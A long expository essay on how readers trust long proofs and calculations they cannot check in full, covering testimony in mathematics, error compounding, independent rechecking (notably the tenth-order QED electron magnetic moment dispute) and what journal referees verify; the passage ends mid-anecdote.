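# Communicating long technical arguments to readers who cannot check every step

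## Checking an argument and taking someone's word for it

A long technical argument, such as a mathematical proof or a physics calculation, leads from premises its readers accept to a conclusion they may not. Even when every step is correct, most readers may be unable to confirm it because there are too many steps, or because the steps require training they lack or depend on computer runs and measurements they cannot repeat. These readers rely at least partly on testimony, which means believing something because someone says it is true, without having the grounds oneself. Philosophers disagree about what such belief is worth, but mathematicians, journal referees and developers of proof-checking software have found ways to reduce how much testimony a reader needs. Most of the evidence comes from mathematics and physics, because people in those fields can usually settle eventually whether an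 argument was wrong.

How much a reader has to take on trust depends partly on how the author writes the argument down. Sitaker (2021), in *The nature of mathematical discourse*, illustrates this with the claim that 48,303 ÷ 27 = 1789. The usual school method multiplies back:

- 1789 × 7 = 12,523
- 1789 × 20 = 35,780
- 12,523 + 35,780 = 48,303

Suppose the author swaps two digits and writes 35,870 in the middle line. The total comes to 48,393, the author announces that 48,393 ÷ 27 = 1789, and the working looks as respectable as before. Sitaker's other layout uses the fact that 27 is 30 − 3:

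- 1789 + 1789 = 3578
- 3578 + 1789 = 5367
- 53,670 − 5367 = 48,303

The first two lines triple the number, adding a zero turns that into thirty times the number, and the last line subtracts three times the number. To defend the false answer 48,393 in this layout, someone would have to write a wrong answer to one of three easy sums. If the error is in the last line, the reader can find it by subtracting 367 from 670, which shows that the result ends in 303. The gain is modest with numbers this small, and the author must now explain where the 30 came from. But Sitaker's general point holds that if the layout makes every error obvious, a reader who sees no error knows there is none, even if the author is incompetent or dishonest.

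### Following the plan and trusting the details

Readers can treat this calculation in three ways. One reader does all the sums. Another sees why thirty times a number minus three times that number is twenty-seven times the number, but trusts the author's sums. A third, in a hurry, just uses the number 1789. Readers of a proof several hundred pages long have the same options. They can follow every step, follow the plan and trust the details, or accept the conclusion without following either.

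Experts, too, normally follow the plan of an argument without checking every step. Easwaran (2009), in *Probabilistic Proofs and Transferability*, accepts that most mathematicians reading a paper check only enough steps to convince themselves that the argument works. Outside their specialty they check less. A topologist may reduce a problem to a claim in algebra and then look up whether algebraists accept the claim. Some proofs are too long for one reader to check in full. The classification of the finite simple groups, a complete list of the basic building blocks of a large family of algebraic structures, took dozens of mathematicians about 10,000 pages across hundreds of papers and books, and although referees have been through all of it, no one person has.

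This division of labour is risky because plans fail in the details. Aberdein (2020), in *Dialogue Types, Argumentation Schemes, and Mathematical Practice*, quotes an ethnographic study of working mathematicians by Michael Barany and Donald MacKenzie. Every researcher they interviewed had stories of conclusions that failed while being written up, or that proved wrong after the paper was drafted, submitted or even accepted. The researchers had been confident of the theory before they began to write.

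### Knowledge that no single person holds

Hardwig (1985), in *Epistemic Dependence*, asks whether a person can rationally trust a conclusion without checking the argument for it. He takes a deliberately hard case, in which a layman has not done the relevant inquiry, could not do it, cannot judge the expert's evidence and may not even understand it. Hardwig holds that the layman can still have good reasons for the belief if he has good reasons to think the expert has them. Otherwise, a very large share of the beliefs in any complex society would be irrational, and that share would grow as the society learned more.

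Experts have to take other people's word for much of their own work. Hardwig's example is a particle-physics article from the early 1980s, with 99 authors, on how often a beam of photons produces particles that contain a charm quark. One author, William Bugg, described the work to him. The team spent about 50 person-years on building equipment and improving the accelerator, and roughly another 50 on collecting data. Five groups in different places then went through more than two million photographs and measured 300,000 interesting events to isolate 47 charm events. Many of the authors would not have known how their colleagues arrived at a given number in the article. All 99 were experimentalists, so none of them could have revised the theory in the ways the result might require, and most theorists could not have run the experiment.

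Hardwig reduces such cases to a small scheme. Anna has established *m*, and Ben has established *n* (Hardwig uses letters instead of names). Carla takes *m* on Anna's word and knows that *m* implies *o*. David takes *n* from Ben and *o* from Carla, and knows that *n* and *o* together imply *p*. Eva hears *p* from David. Nobody in the group has the evidence for the whole chain, so does anybody know that *p*? Hardwig sees two ways to avoid saying that most science is not knowledge. Either David and Eva know *p* vicariously, without having the evidence for it, or only the group as a whole knows it. He leaves the choice to his readers. On either answer, someone looking for a single expert who holds the entire argument may find that none exists.

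Hardwig also makes a more contentious claim, that an expert's word gives the layman no evidence for *p* itself. He argues that learning that an expert has evidence for *p* does not strengthen the case for *p*. Moretti, in *Evidence of expert's evidence is evidence*, replies with a probability theorem about when support passes along a chain of claims. Almassi, in *Experts, Evidence, and Epistemic Independence*, also drops the claim but keeps Hardwig's account of how experts depend on one another. Moretti and Almassi seem right, because if an expert is more likely to assert *p* when it is true than when it is false, hearing the assertion should raise a listener's confidence in *p*. Most of Hardwig's position survives without the claim, as he says himself. The layman's reasons still depend on the expert's, and if the expert has none, nothing supports the report.

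Nobody holds a long proof in mind all at once. At step 40, the reader relies on remembering that step 12 was sound. The philosopher Tyler Burge argued in 1993 that the reliability of the reader's memory is not an extra premise in the proof, because memory enables the reader to carry the reasoning through but adds nothing to its force. De Toffoli (2021) describes this argument in *Groundwork for a Fallibilist Account of Mathematics* and says the same of writing the steps on paper. Burge treats testimony similarly. A listener may by default accept what someone intelligibly presents as true, unless there are reasons for doubt, and so can benefit from a justification without rebuilding it.

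Taking someone's word for a claim can preserve their justification only if they had one. Around 1637 Pierre de Fermat wrote in the margin of a book that the equation *xⁿ* + *yⁿ* = *zⁿ* has no solution in positive whole numbers when *n* is greater than 2, and that he had a marvellous proof for which the margin was too small. Andrew Wiles published a proof in 1995, with help from Richard Taylor. Longworth's *In the Margins* (2015) asks whether anyone could have known the theorem earlier on Fermat's word, and finds good reason to think that Fermat had no proof and came to realise this. In later letters Fermat challenged people to prove only the special cases *n* = 3 and *n* = 4. He had also claimed a proof that every number of the form 2^(2ⁿ) + 1 is prime, but in 1732 Leonhard Euler showed that one of them, 4,294,967,297, is divisible by 641. So although Fermat was brilliant and mostly reliable,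 and his theorem was true, he probably had no proof that could justify believing it on his word.

### Proofs that do not need the author's word

Easwaran calls a proof transferable when a reader with the right expertise will come to believe the conclusion just by considering the statements in the proof. It makes no difference how the author arrived at those statements or whether the author is competent. The clearest example of what this definition rules out is a method that mathematicians trust in private but do not accept as proof.

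The Miller–Rabin test is a fast way of finding out whether a large number *N* is prime. It picks a smaller number at random and runs a short calculation with it. If *N* is prime, the calculation never raises an alarm. If *N* is composite, at least three quarters of the smaller numbers raise one, so a composite *N* survives *k* independent picks with a probability of at most (1/4)ᵏ. Bayes' theorem, the rule for revising a probability in the light of evidence, turns this into a bound on the doubt that remains:

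P(*N* is composite, given that it survived) ≤ (1/4)ᵏ × the prior odds that *N* is composite

Someone who starts with odds of a thousand to one against *N* being prime needs only twenty picks to bring their doubt below one in a billion.

Suppose the author publishes the twenty numbers. Up to a quarter of the numbers below a composite *N* fail to reveal that it is composite, so a dishonest author could have listed only those. The reader can redo every calculation but still has to trust that the author picked the numbers at random. The argument is therefore not transferable, although it is very probably more reliable than the 10,000 pages on finite simple groups, which almost certainly contain some invalid steps. A reader who wants only the answer may reasonably care more about reliability than transferability.

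Jackson (2009), in *Randomized Arguments are Transferable*, argues that randomised arguments are also transferable on any suitable definition. Easwaran had anticipated one argument for this, that readers can rerun the test with their own random numbers. He replies that they then have new evidence and a different series of steps, so the author's proof has not been transferred to them. The difference matters little to someone who only needs to know whether *N* is prime, but it matters more to a community over decades. When every published argument is open to inspection, later mathematicians with stricter standards can find old mistakes, and nobody needs special authority. Easwaran offers transferability as a description of what mathematicians accept, and leaves open whether they are right to insist on it.

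Published proofs also contain many gaps. Don Fallis made this point in *Intentional gaps in mathematical proofs* (2003), and Easwaran recounts several of his examples. Kurt Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, which says that certain formal systems cannot prove their own consistency, depends on carrying out the proof of his first theorem inside such a system. Gödel asserted that this could be done, but nobody published the full proof until decades later. Mathematicians also cite "folk theorems" for which no complete, correct proof is in print, and slightly altered versions of standard theorems that nobody has verified. Fallis concluded that mathematicians have no good grounds for rejecting randomised arguments while they accept proofs like these.

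Easwaran concedes the gaps but replies that a gap does no harm if the relevant specialists can follow the argument despite it and be convinced, and if the step is in fact valid. This makes transferability relative to the reader. A set theorist may accept the remark that a result follows by a straightforward use of the axiom of choice, while a number theorist would want the steps spelled out and most other people could follow neither version. For *Acceptable gaps in mathematical proofs*, Andersen (2020) interviewed mathematicians about how they referee papers and found that refereeing limits certain kinds of deliberate gap. Still, a gap that a specialist could fill gives less assurance than one a specialist has filled, and outsiders usually cannot tell the two apart.

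### How many checkers, and how independent

Mathematicians do rely on one another's word. *The role of testimony in mathematics* (Andersen, Andersen and Sørensen, 2020) reports that many want several experts to have checked a proof before they use its result in their own work without checking it themselves. The paper's explanation is that experts differ in background knowledge and in how they prefer to test an argument, so each further reader who finds nothing wrong makes a serious error less likely.

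De Toffoli agrees up to a point, but doubts that the checks are independent in practice. Suppose, for illustration, that each reader has a 30 per cent chance of missing a given error. Three readers who work independently will all miss it less than 3 per cent of the time, but three who share the same blind spot will all miss it 30 per cent of the time, as often as one reader alone. Colleagues who accept the result because the first reader accepted it also add nothing, however many of them there are. So it matters who checked a proof and whom they were relying on, which a count of names will not show.

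De Toffoli's own account starts from the fact that careful people get proofs wrong. In 1910 Max Dehn published an argument for a lemma about surfaces in three-dimensional spaces. Other mathematicians used the lemma to prove further results until Hellmuth Kneser found a serious gap in the argument in 1929, and Christos Papakyriakopoulos did not prove the lemma until 1957. In 1879 Alfred Kempe published an argument that four colours suffice for any map, and it stood for 11 years before anyone showed that it was flawed. If justification required a correct proof, Dehn and Kempe would have been no more justified than a crank who shows his work to nobody. She therefore ties mathematical justification to what she calls a simil-proof. This is an argument that trained people can grasp from a written version (jointly, if it is too long for one of them), that some people have accepted after checking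 all its parts, and that broadly meets the standards of the field. Most simil-proofs, one hopes, are proofs, but a person can be justified in relying on one that later turns out to be wrong.

De Toffoli insists that other people must be able to examine the argument. She imagines a mathematician called Gianna who is right almost every time but cannot give arguments, and whose way of reaching her conclusions nobody can inspect. Gianna may be more reliable than all her colleagues, but when she is wrong, neither she nor anyone else can find the mistake, so in De Toffoli's sense her beliefs are not mathematically justified. De Toffoli applies this standard to the person who vouches for a result, and allows that people who merely use the result can know it by testimony alone.

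### Three questions a reader may be asking

Much of this disagreement is easier to handle if readers separate whether the conclusion is true, whether the argument for it is sound, and whether they understand why it holds. Kempe's conclusion was true, but his argument was unsound. The same was true of the proof of Fermat's theorem that Wiles announced in 1993, in which a significant gap came to light within months. Anyone who took Wiles's word for both that year was correct about the theorem but mistaken about the proof.

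Readers can learn from testimony that a conclusion is true. They can also learn that the argument is sound, if the people testifying have checked this particular argument and not just found its conclusion plausible. Testimony does much less for understanding. Longworth suggests that someone who has followed a proof may be better off than someone who has only heard the result, even if both know it, because the first has an understanding or an ability that the second lacks. But a reader can verify every line of a long proof and still have no idea why the theorem is true. Conversely, a reader who has grasped the plan may see why the result ought to hold without having read a detail that would invalidate the proof. *Epistemic Value of Proof* goes further and argues that correctness, in the sense that someone could translate the proof into a formal system, is neither necessary nor sufficient for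 a proof to have value as a source of knowledge. Fallis thought understanding was desirable in a proof but not essential, and journals do publish proofs that explain very little when they are the first to establish an interesting result.

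## How errors build up in a long calculation, and what recalculating adds

Someone who trusts the details of a long argument needs every one of them to be right, and each further step makes that less likely. Suppose every step has the same chance *e* of being wrong, whatever happened in the others. One step is then right with probability 1 − *e*, two steps are both right with probability (1 − *e*)², and for *n* steps

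P(no errors) = (1 − *e*)ⁿ

An author who averages one error per thousand steps is careful by most standards, but has only about a 37 per cent chance of completing a 1,000-step calculation without an error (0.999 to the power of 1,000 is about 0.37). For a 95 per cent chance, the author would have to average only one error in about 20,000 steps.

Checking is an easier way to improve the odds. If a checker finds 70 per cent of the errors and the author repairs them, the chance of an error-free calculation rises to 74 per cent. Three independent checkers miss only 2.7 per cent of the errors (0.3³), which raises the chance to 97 per cent. But suppose every checker misses the same tenth of the errors, perhaps because they all learned the same wrong formula, and each finds 70 per cent of the rest. Three checkers then raise the chance to only 88 per cent, and more checkers cannot raise it much above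 90.

| Checking | Average number of errors left | Chance of no error |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 37% |
| One checker | 0.3 | 74% |
| Three independent checkers | 0.027 | 97% |
| Three checkers with a shared blind spot | 0.124 | 88% |
| Any number of checkers with that blind spot | at least 0.1 | at most 90% |

No real calculation fits these assumptions exactly. Some steps are harder than others, checkers sometimes change steps that were right, and repairs can fail. Errors also come in clusters, because an author who misunderstands a definition may get five steps wrong at once. If wrong steps always came in fives, an average of one wrong step per calculation would leave 82 per cent of calculations without errors, instead of 37 per cent. The 70 per cent is only an illustration, and real referees may find far more or far fewer errors.

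The 74 per cent figure hardly depends on what the checker reports. It applies whether the checker found errors that the author then repaired or found none, because when the error rate is known, the number of errors found gives no information about the number missed. In practice nobody knows the rate, so a checker who finds a dozen errors has learned that the author is careless and should expect that more remain.

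An error in one step does not always make the conclusion false. Later steps may not use the part that is wrong, two errors may cancel, or someone may find another way to prove the result, as mathematicians eventually did for Dehn's lemma and the four-colour theorem. So although the argument has only a 37 per cent chance of being free of errors, its conclusion may be much more likely to be true. An error is more likely to make the conclusion false when the conclusion is a precise number, because most errors will change it at least slightly.

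### Hume's argument that doubt compounds

David Hume's *Of scepticism with regard to reason*, a section of his *Treatise of Human Nature* (1739), begins with mathematics. Its rules are certain, but people make mistakes in applying them. They therefore have to treat their own reasoning as a cause that usually produces truth but sometimes fails, and estimate its reliability from its record. Mattey's *Notes on Hume's Treatise* summarises Hume's example of mathematicians who grow more confident in a result as they recheck it, ask their peers and see how people respond to the published version. Hume concludes that the result is still only highly probable, even in something as simple as adding up a long list of numbers. He thought that if people consistently judged their reasoning this way, it would destroy all belief.

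Hume's argument so far agrees with the arithmetic above, but he then points out that estimating one's own reliability is also fallible reasoning. Allowing for error in that estimate weakens the original belief a little. The allowance may also be mistaken, so it needs its own allowance, and the process never ends. Hume expects nothing of the original belief to survive, because "No finite object can subsist under a decrease repeated in infinitum" (Standard Ebooks edition).

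Hume's argument has had a poor reception. *Scepticism with regard to Reason* quotes the philosopher David Stove, who thought it one of the worst arguments ever to fool a man of genius, and describes this verdict as extreme but not unusual. Hume's contemporary Thomas Reid also attacked the argument, although he agreed that reason cannot be defended by reason.

For a long time, the standard objection to Hume's argument was that doubt about an estimate need not lower it. In the thousand-step calculation, doubt can even raise the estimate. Suppose the author's error rate is equally likely to be 0.05 or 0.15 per cent, so that the average is still 0.1 per cent. The chance of a calculation without errors is 61 per cent at the lower rate and 22 per cent at the higher, which averages to about 41 per cent. If the rate were known to be 0.1 per cent, the chance would be 37 per cent. Hume's claim about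 endless decreases is also mathematically wrong if the decreases shrink quickly enough. Taking off 10 per cent, then 1 per cent, then 0.1 per cent and so on for ever leaves about 89 per cent of the original.

Many recent defenders of Hume reject the standard objection. Millican (2018), in *Hume's Pivotal Argument, and His Supposed Obligation of Reason*, makes a more basic objection, that reason does not oblige anyone to begin the regress. He thinks earlier discussions missed this because they did not work through specific examples. He also finds signs that Hume had changed his mind by the time of his *Enquiry* of 1748, which has many more examples. Millican's objection seems right for calculations. An author who learns that the checker was ill that week has a reason to revise the estimate, but has no reason to keep lowering it merely because it was a judgement.

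Hume did not expect anyone to stop believing things. According to *Probability and Skepticism About Reason in Hume's Treatise*, he notes that people keep some degree of belief, and says he gave the argument only to support his theory that causal reasoning rests on custom.

### When the argument is likelier to fail than the event is to happen

Doubt about an argument matters most when the argument's conclusion is an extremely small probability. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, imagine a report that puts the chance of some catastrophe at one in a billion. Let X stand for "the catastrophe occurs" and A for "the argument is sound". The report's figure is P(X|A), the probability of X if A is true, whereas the reader wants P(X):

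P(X) = P(X|A) P(A) + P(X|not A) P(not A)

Suppose the argument looks very solid, and the reader puts the chance of a serious flaw at one in a thousand and the chance of catastrophe if it is flawed also at only one in a thousand. The first term is then just under one in a billion, and the second is 0.001 × 0.001, or one in a million. The total is about a thousand times the report's figure, and nearly all of it comes from the possibility that the report is wrong.

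The same holds for a claim that something is impossible, since P(X) can be positive even when P(X|A) = 0. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) mentions a talk in which the physicist Michelangelo Mangano put the chance of a black-hole disaster at the Large Hadron Collider, a particle accelerator at CERN, below 10⁻⁴⁰. If there is one chance in a million that the argument behind such a number is flawed, it hardly matters to the reader whether the exponent is −40 or −20.

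When the report's figure is one in a billion, doubt about the argument should raise the probability, because almost any alternative is higher. By the same reasoning, doubt should lower a probability that is extremely close to one. Ord and colleagues agree that doubt could just as well lower an ordinary probability as raise it.

The harder problem is that nobody knows how to estimate P(X|not A), the probability of the disaster if the report is wrong. If it were one in a million instead of one in a thousand, the total would be only two in a billion, close to the report's original figure. So the reader's estimate of one in a million is no better supported than the two guesses used to calculate it. Still, the formula shows that a reader who accepts one in a billion as the overall probability must also think the disaster would be very unlikely even if the report were wrong.

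The safety case for the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider, an accelerator in New York State, had a flaw of this kind. Some physicists had asked whether its collisions could produce "strange matter", a hypothetical substance that might convert ordinary matter into more of itself. A 1999 analysis estimated how much strange matter cosmic rays would produce when they collide in open space, based on how often those collisions happen. Magnetic fields in the galaxy would slow the fragments down, and newly forming stars would eventually absorb them. The analysis combined this with estimates of how often stars explode, and put the risk below two in a billion per year of operation. The whole calculation took about 30 steps. Ord and colleagues point out that one chance in 10,000 of a mistake at each step would give a 0.3 per cent chance of a mistake somewhere, which is far higher than the estimated risk.

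In 2005, after the collider had been running for five years, Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom found that the safety argument had overlooked a selection effect. Observers can exist only where their planet has survived, so Earth's survival is weaker evidence of safety than it seems. Their corrected estimate of the risk was below one in a trillion per year, lower than the original. Ord and colleagues rightly take the episode as evidence that experts miss flaws in important arguments. But the conclusion held even though the argument was flawed, which is a reason not to set P(X|not A) too high.

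Their formula also shows why a second argument helps, provided it does not fail for the same reasons as the first. They praise a 2008 study of black holes by Steven Giddings and Mangano for offering three arguments, each of which applies if the one before it fails. The study argues that, under several theories, black holes made in a collider would decay. If they did not decay, they would be unlikely to lose their electric charge in the way the danger requires. If they did lose it, cosmic rays should already have produced black holes that destroyed white dwarfs and neutron stars which astronomers can still see.

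Recalculation guards against only some of the ways an argument can be unsound. Ord and colleagues divide these into an inadequate theory, an inadequate model of the situation and a mistake in the calculation. The designers of the Castle Bravo nuclear test of 1954 predicted a yield of 4 to 8 megatons, but the bomb yielded 15. They understood the physics, but their model left out a reaction involving lithium-7, so redoing the same sums correctly would have given the same wrong answer.

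### Error rates in published mathematics

Nobody has a good figure for how often published mathematics is wrong. Ord and colleagues found no reliable statistics on calculation errors in scientific papers of any kind, and made do with substitutes:

- Journals in a large biomedical database had retracted about 6 papers in every 100,000. A statistical model suggested that the rate would be between 0.1 and 1 per cent if every journal received as much scrutiny as the leading ones.
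- In a sample of papers from *Nature* and the *British Medical Journal*, about 11 per cent of the statistical results contained errors, mostly in rounding or copying.
- Hospital staff got the dose wrong in about 1 to 2 per cent of the drugs they gave.

None of these is a measure of errors in proofs. Ord and colleagues suggest that the hard sciences may be less prone to error, and that retractions set only a lower limit on serious flaws. Retractions are a particularly poor guide to errors in mathematics, because a flawed paper that few people read can stay uncorrected indefinitely, and an author may publish a short correction, or nothing at all, when a specialist can fill the gap. Barany and MacKenzie's stories show that results often fail before publication, but not how often flawed results are published.

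When a result depends on many papers, the range of 0.1 to 1 per cent is too wide for a reader to judge whether they are all likely to be sound. For a theorem that needs 300 papers, the probability that all are sound is 74 per cent if each has a 0.1 per cent chance of a serious flaw, and 5 per cent if each has a 1 per cent chance.

### Twelve thousand diagrams

Physicists have documented the errors in one very long calculation in unusual detail. An electron behaves like a tiny magnet, and in the simplest theory a number called *g*, which describes the magnet's strength, is exactly 2. The electron's interaction with light makes the true value slightly larger. Physicists work with half the excess, *a* = (*g* − 2)/2, which they have measured as 0.00115965218059, with an uncertainty of 13 in the last two digits. Quantum electrodynamics, the theory of how light and charged particles interact, predicts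 it mainly through a series:

*a* ≈ 0.5 (α/π) − 0.328 (α/π)² + 1.181 (α/π)³ − 1.912 (α/π)⁴ + *A* (α/π)⁵ + …

The fine-structure constant α, about 1/137, measures the strength of the electromagnetic force. Each coefficient is a sum over Feynman diagrams, which are drawings of the ways the particles can interact, and each diagram stands for an integral. *Rapid, High-Precision Numerical Evaluation of Multiloop Feynman Diagrams* (Easther, 2026) gives 72 diagrams for the third coefficient, 891 for the fourth and 12,672 for *A*. Physicists call the *A* term the tenth-order term because it contains the tenth power of the electron's charge.

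Robert Karplus and Norman Kroll made an early error in calculating the second coefficient, as Volkov (2024) recounts in *Calculation of the total 10-th order QED contribution*. André Petermann and Charles Sommerfield independently published the correct value in 1957. Physicists now have essentially exact values for the first four coefficients, but they can calculate the tenth-order term only numerically.

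Tatsumi Aoyama, Masashi Hayakawa, Toichiro Kinoshita and Makiko Nio published the first complete result for the tenth-order term in 2012. The hardest part, which they call Set V, consists of 6,354 diagrams in which no electron line closes into a loop. They combined these into 389 integrals with up to 13 variables each. These integrals are too complicated to solve exactly, so the group used a Monte Carlo method, in which a computer evaluates the formula at billions of random points and averages the results. The answer has a statistical uncertainty that shrinks as the number of points grows. Their program, VEGAS, adjusts as it runs to put more points in the regions that need them most.

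In 2015 the group's value for Set V was 8.723 ± 0.336. In *Revised and Improved Value of the QED Tenth-Order Electron Anomalous Magnetic Moment*, Aoyama, Kinoshita and Nio (2017) evaluated all 389 integrals again with different integration variables. The new total was lower by 0.93, and nearly all of the change came from one integral, X024. The old code for X024 gave two neighbouring electron lines exactly half each when it should have let their shares vary, so the computer integrated over 10 dimensions instead of 11.

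A program had generated almost all of the roughly 100,000 lines of code for each integral. People edited only the 30 lines that assigned the variables, and the mistake was in those. Correcting it moved the Set V total by −1.25, nearly four times the published uncertainty, which covered random sampling error but not programming mistakes. One wrong assignment in 389 is an error rate of about 0.26 per cent, though a single case is a weak basis for any rate. At that rate, the chance of getting all 389 right is 37 per cent, the same as in the thousand-step example.

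### Five standard errors apart

Sergey Volkov recalculated Set V by a different method and in 2019 published a value of 6.793 ± 0.090. The group's value that year was 7.668 ± 0.159. Volkov then calculated the other 6,318 diagrams, which do contain loops, and got −0.9377 ± 0.0035, where the group had −0.933 ± 0.017. The two results also agreed very well for each of the 31 classes of these diagrams. So the discrepancy came from Set V. Volkov calculated it again with a modified method and new programs, and got 6.857 ± 0.081.

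His combined results for the complete tenth-order term differed from the group's by five standard errors, or five times the uncertainty in the difference. If both calculations and their uncertainties were correct, chance would produce a gap that large less than once in a million tries.

Experiments could not settle the disagreement. A gap of about 0.8 in the tenth-order coefficient changes the predicted *a* by roughly 5 × 10⁻¹⁴, less than half the uncertainty in the best measurement. The prediction also needs an independently measured value of α, and the most precise values, from experiments with caesium and rubidium atoms, differ by more than five standard errors. *Lepton anomalous magnetic moments* (2025) reports that the difference between the caesium and rubidium values is still unresolved.

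| Result for Set V | Value | Uncertainty |
|---|---|---|
| Aoyama's group, 2015 | 8.723 | 0.336 |
| Aoyama's group, 2017, X024 corrected | 7.606 | 0.192 |
| Aoyama's group, 2019 | 7.668 | 0.159 |
| Volkov, 2019 | 6.793 | 0.090 |
| Volkov, 2024, second calculation | 6.857 | 0.081 |
| Aoyama's group, 2024, 98 integrals redone | 6.800 | 0.128 |

The last row comes from *Verification of the tenth-Order QED contribution to the anomalous magnetic moment* (Aoyama, Hayakawa and colleagues, 2024), which traced the gap. Volkov had published his values for individual diagrams along with his 2019 paper, so the group could compare the two calculations piece by piece. The pieces were not expected to match, because many of the integrals contain infinities that have to cancel, and the two calculations subtracted them in different ways. This leaves different finite remainders even when both calculations are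 right. Volkov had also evaluated 3,213 diagrams separately, while the group had evaluated 389 combined integrals.

Aoyama and colleagues therefore predicted how much the two results should differ for each of their 389 integrals. They used only quantities from simpler diagrams, which they knew much more accurately. For example, their value for the integral X001 was −0.1608, and Volkov's nine corresponding diagrams added up to 0.5810, a difference of −0.7418. The predicted difference was −0.7385. The remaining −0.0033 was smaller in size than its uncertainty of 0.0063, so the two calculations agreed.

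The other 388 comparisons showed no clear discrepancy either, and the team concluded that both sides had set up their integrals correctly. But in 98 integrals whose diagrams contain a single, simple self-energy part (in which the electron emits a photon and reabsorbs it), the small differences added up to +0.994 ± 0.073 instead of cancelling out, enough to explain the whole gap.

The average leftover in this group was about 0.010, against a typical uncertainty of about 0.007, so no single one would cause concern. Over 98 integrals, random errors grow by a factor of about 10, the square root of 98, because they partly cancel, while a consistent bias grows by the full factor of 98. In the total, the bias was therefore nearly 14 times as large as the uncertainty.

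The team then reran the 98 integrals with the same program, but with 10 to 40 billion sampling points per run. This took about 32 million processor-hours, or more than 3,600 years on a single processor core. Each new value was consistent with the old one, but 85 of the 98 were lower, and the total fell by 0.803. Set V came to 6.800 ± 0.128, in agreement with Volkov. Adding the group's own figure of −0.930 for the diagrams with loops gives a tenth-order coefficient of about 5.87, compared with Volkov's 5.891. *The anomalous magnetic moment of the muon in the Standard Model* (2025), a review of the same theory for the electron's heavier relative, reports the comparison and the updated value.

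Aoyama and colleagues attribute the gap to a hidden bias in the numerical integration, but they do not say exactly how it arose. The formulas change very steeply near the points where infinities cancel. Volkov warns that sharp peaks can make a Monte Carlo program underestimate its error, and something similar may have happened here. The group had missed the bias partly because these 98 integrals seemed well behaved. They had been spending their extra computing time on the integrals with the largest stated uncertainties, which makes sense only if those uncertainties are right.

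### What made the second calculation independent

The group's own rerun in 2017 found the mistake in X024 because it used new integration variables, and the mistake was in the old choice of variables. But both runs used VEGAS on integrals from the same code generator. Aoyama, Kinoshita and Nio took the agreement between runs with different variables as a sign that the numerical integration was reliable. That test missed the bias, much as every checker in the example at the start misses the last tenth of the errors.

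Volkov's method differed from the group's at almost every stage where a mistake could enter. He wrote his own programs, treated the diagrams one at a time and used a different rule to subtract the infinities. His Monte Carlo program chose its sampling points from the structure of each diagram, whereas VEGAS adapts its sampling as it runs. In the 2024 calculation he also used two random-number generators, in case one of them was faulty, and tracked rounding errors by computing a range for each value instead of a single number. The code for Set V was 294 gigabytes, too long for anyone to check by reading.

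Both calculations still started from quantum electrodynamics and the same set of diagrams, and both used random sampling. If the theory left something out, their results would agree and both be wrong about the electron. Volkov's second calculation kept his general approach, so it was less independent of his first than of the group's work, but it did make a coding slip or a statistical fluke in his 2019 result much less likely.

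If physicists had had only the two totals to compare, they would have known that something was wrong but not where. They might have rerun all 389 integrals, using a great deal of computing time, or taken an average that neither calculation supported. Because Volkov had published his results diagram by diagram, the group could narrow the search to 98 integrals. The same data gave them evidence that the formulas on both sides were right. Agreement between the totals would not have shown this, because errors in different diagrams can cancel.

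Easther has since replaced each integral with a regular sum over a grid instead of using random sampling. The sum approaches the exact answer very quickly as the grid gets finer. With Monte Carlo, each extra digit of accuracy takes a hundred times more computing, and by Easther's estimate six digits for the third-coefficient integrals would take years. The new method takes minutes. A bias in random sampling could not carry over into it, although it has its own approximation errors.

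Anthropic's AI model Claude Opus 5.5 wrote all of Easther's code from his high-level instructions. To check the code, Easther relies mainly on its agreement with known results, and he says that others have also replicated parts of it. He has run it on all the diagrams for the first four coefficients, where the known values are a demanding test. But he borrowed Volkov's rule for subtracting infinities, so a mistake in that rule could affect both his results and Volkov's. For the tenth-order term, he has evaluated only a sample of the diagrams, and the full set would still take a great deal of computation. No exact values exist for that term's diagrams, so he had to judge the sample's accuracy against earlier Monte Carlo results.

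## What referees check and how many errors they find

Few long arguments get a second calculation as thorough as Volkov's. Most get a referee, an expert whom a journal asks to examine a paper, usually anonymously, before the editors decide whether to publish it. The referee owes the journal a serious effort to verify the details, but publication does not guarantee that the paper is correct, though outsiders often assume it does. Granville (2023), in *Accepted Proofs*, writes that the author remains responsible for correctness however much scrutiny a paper has had. Granville, a number theorist who edits several journals, is unusually frank about what referees leave unchecked.

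### Where a referee looks

A referee usually first asks whether the result is believable, new and interesting enough for the journal, then checks the text for faults. In an advanced paper, the overall strategy matters most. Granville (2023) writes in *Proof in the Time of Machines* that mathematicians accept a sophisticated proof once experts understand its whole strategy and a specialist in each technique can verify the part that uses it.

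A leading journal asked Granville to referee a 104-page paper that built on several hundred other pages, all published in the previous five years. He is an expert in the field, but the work still took him weeks, even though he trusted the authors' technical skill enough not to check every detail. A referee from another field would have had to check everything, because it would all have been new, and might have found after several weeks that the job was impossible.

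Experts skip over familiar steps because the same kind of argument has worked many times before, and because a small change will usually fix any slip. Many referees even tell the editor that they do not need to see the revised version, because they are sure the author can fix the faults they have listed. Readers have good reason to believe a theorem if the errors in its proof are likely to be easy to fix, but the printed proof stays wrong until someone fixes them.

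One common mistake occurs in steps that look familiar. An author may say near the start of a paper that every function in it is of some well-behaved kind, and then leave this condition out of the individual theorems. Someone later quotes one of the theorems word for word and applies it to a function of a different kind. A referee who looks up the theorem will find that the quotation is accurate, and is unlikely to read the whole older paper. An expert is more likely to notice that the theorem cannot hold so generally.

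If a step is new and much depends on it, an expert may redo it. James Maynard's work on small gaps between prime numbers needs a polynomial in 105 variables, of degree at most 11, that makes a certain quantity larger than 4. Granville had thought about similar questions for years and was sceptical when Maynard first told him he had found one. He followed Maynard's method and got the same answer. Then he tried his own variations, because he worried that Maynard's persuasive writing had concealed a mistake. He could do this because Maynard had explained the thinking behind each stage of the calculation, which was more useful to a checker than the raw figures.

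### Errors that surface when someone uses the result

In Granville's experience, other researchers usually discover that a published theorem is wrong by applying it and deducing something false, or something too good to be true, rather than by rereading the proof more carefully.

He was involved in one such discovery. Near a large number *N*, the average gap between consecutive primes is about the natural logarithm of *N*. In 2003 Dan Goldston and Cem Yildirim announced a proof that, for any fixed fraction, however small, infinitely many gaps are smaller than that fraction of the average. At the time nobody could prove this even for a tenth. Their preprint gave the new part of the argument in full and only sketched some technical lemmas, which resembled results already in print. Experts believed the proof, and prominent mathematicians praised it to the press.

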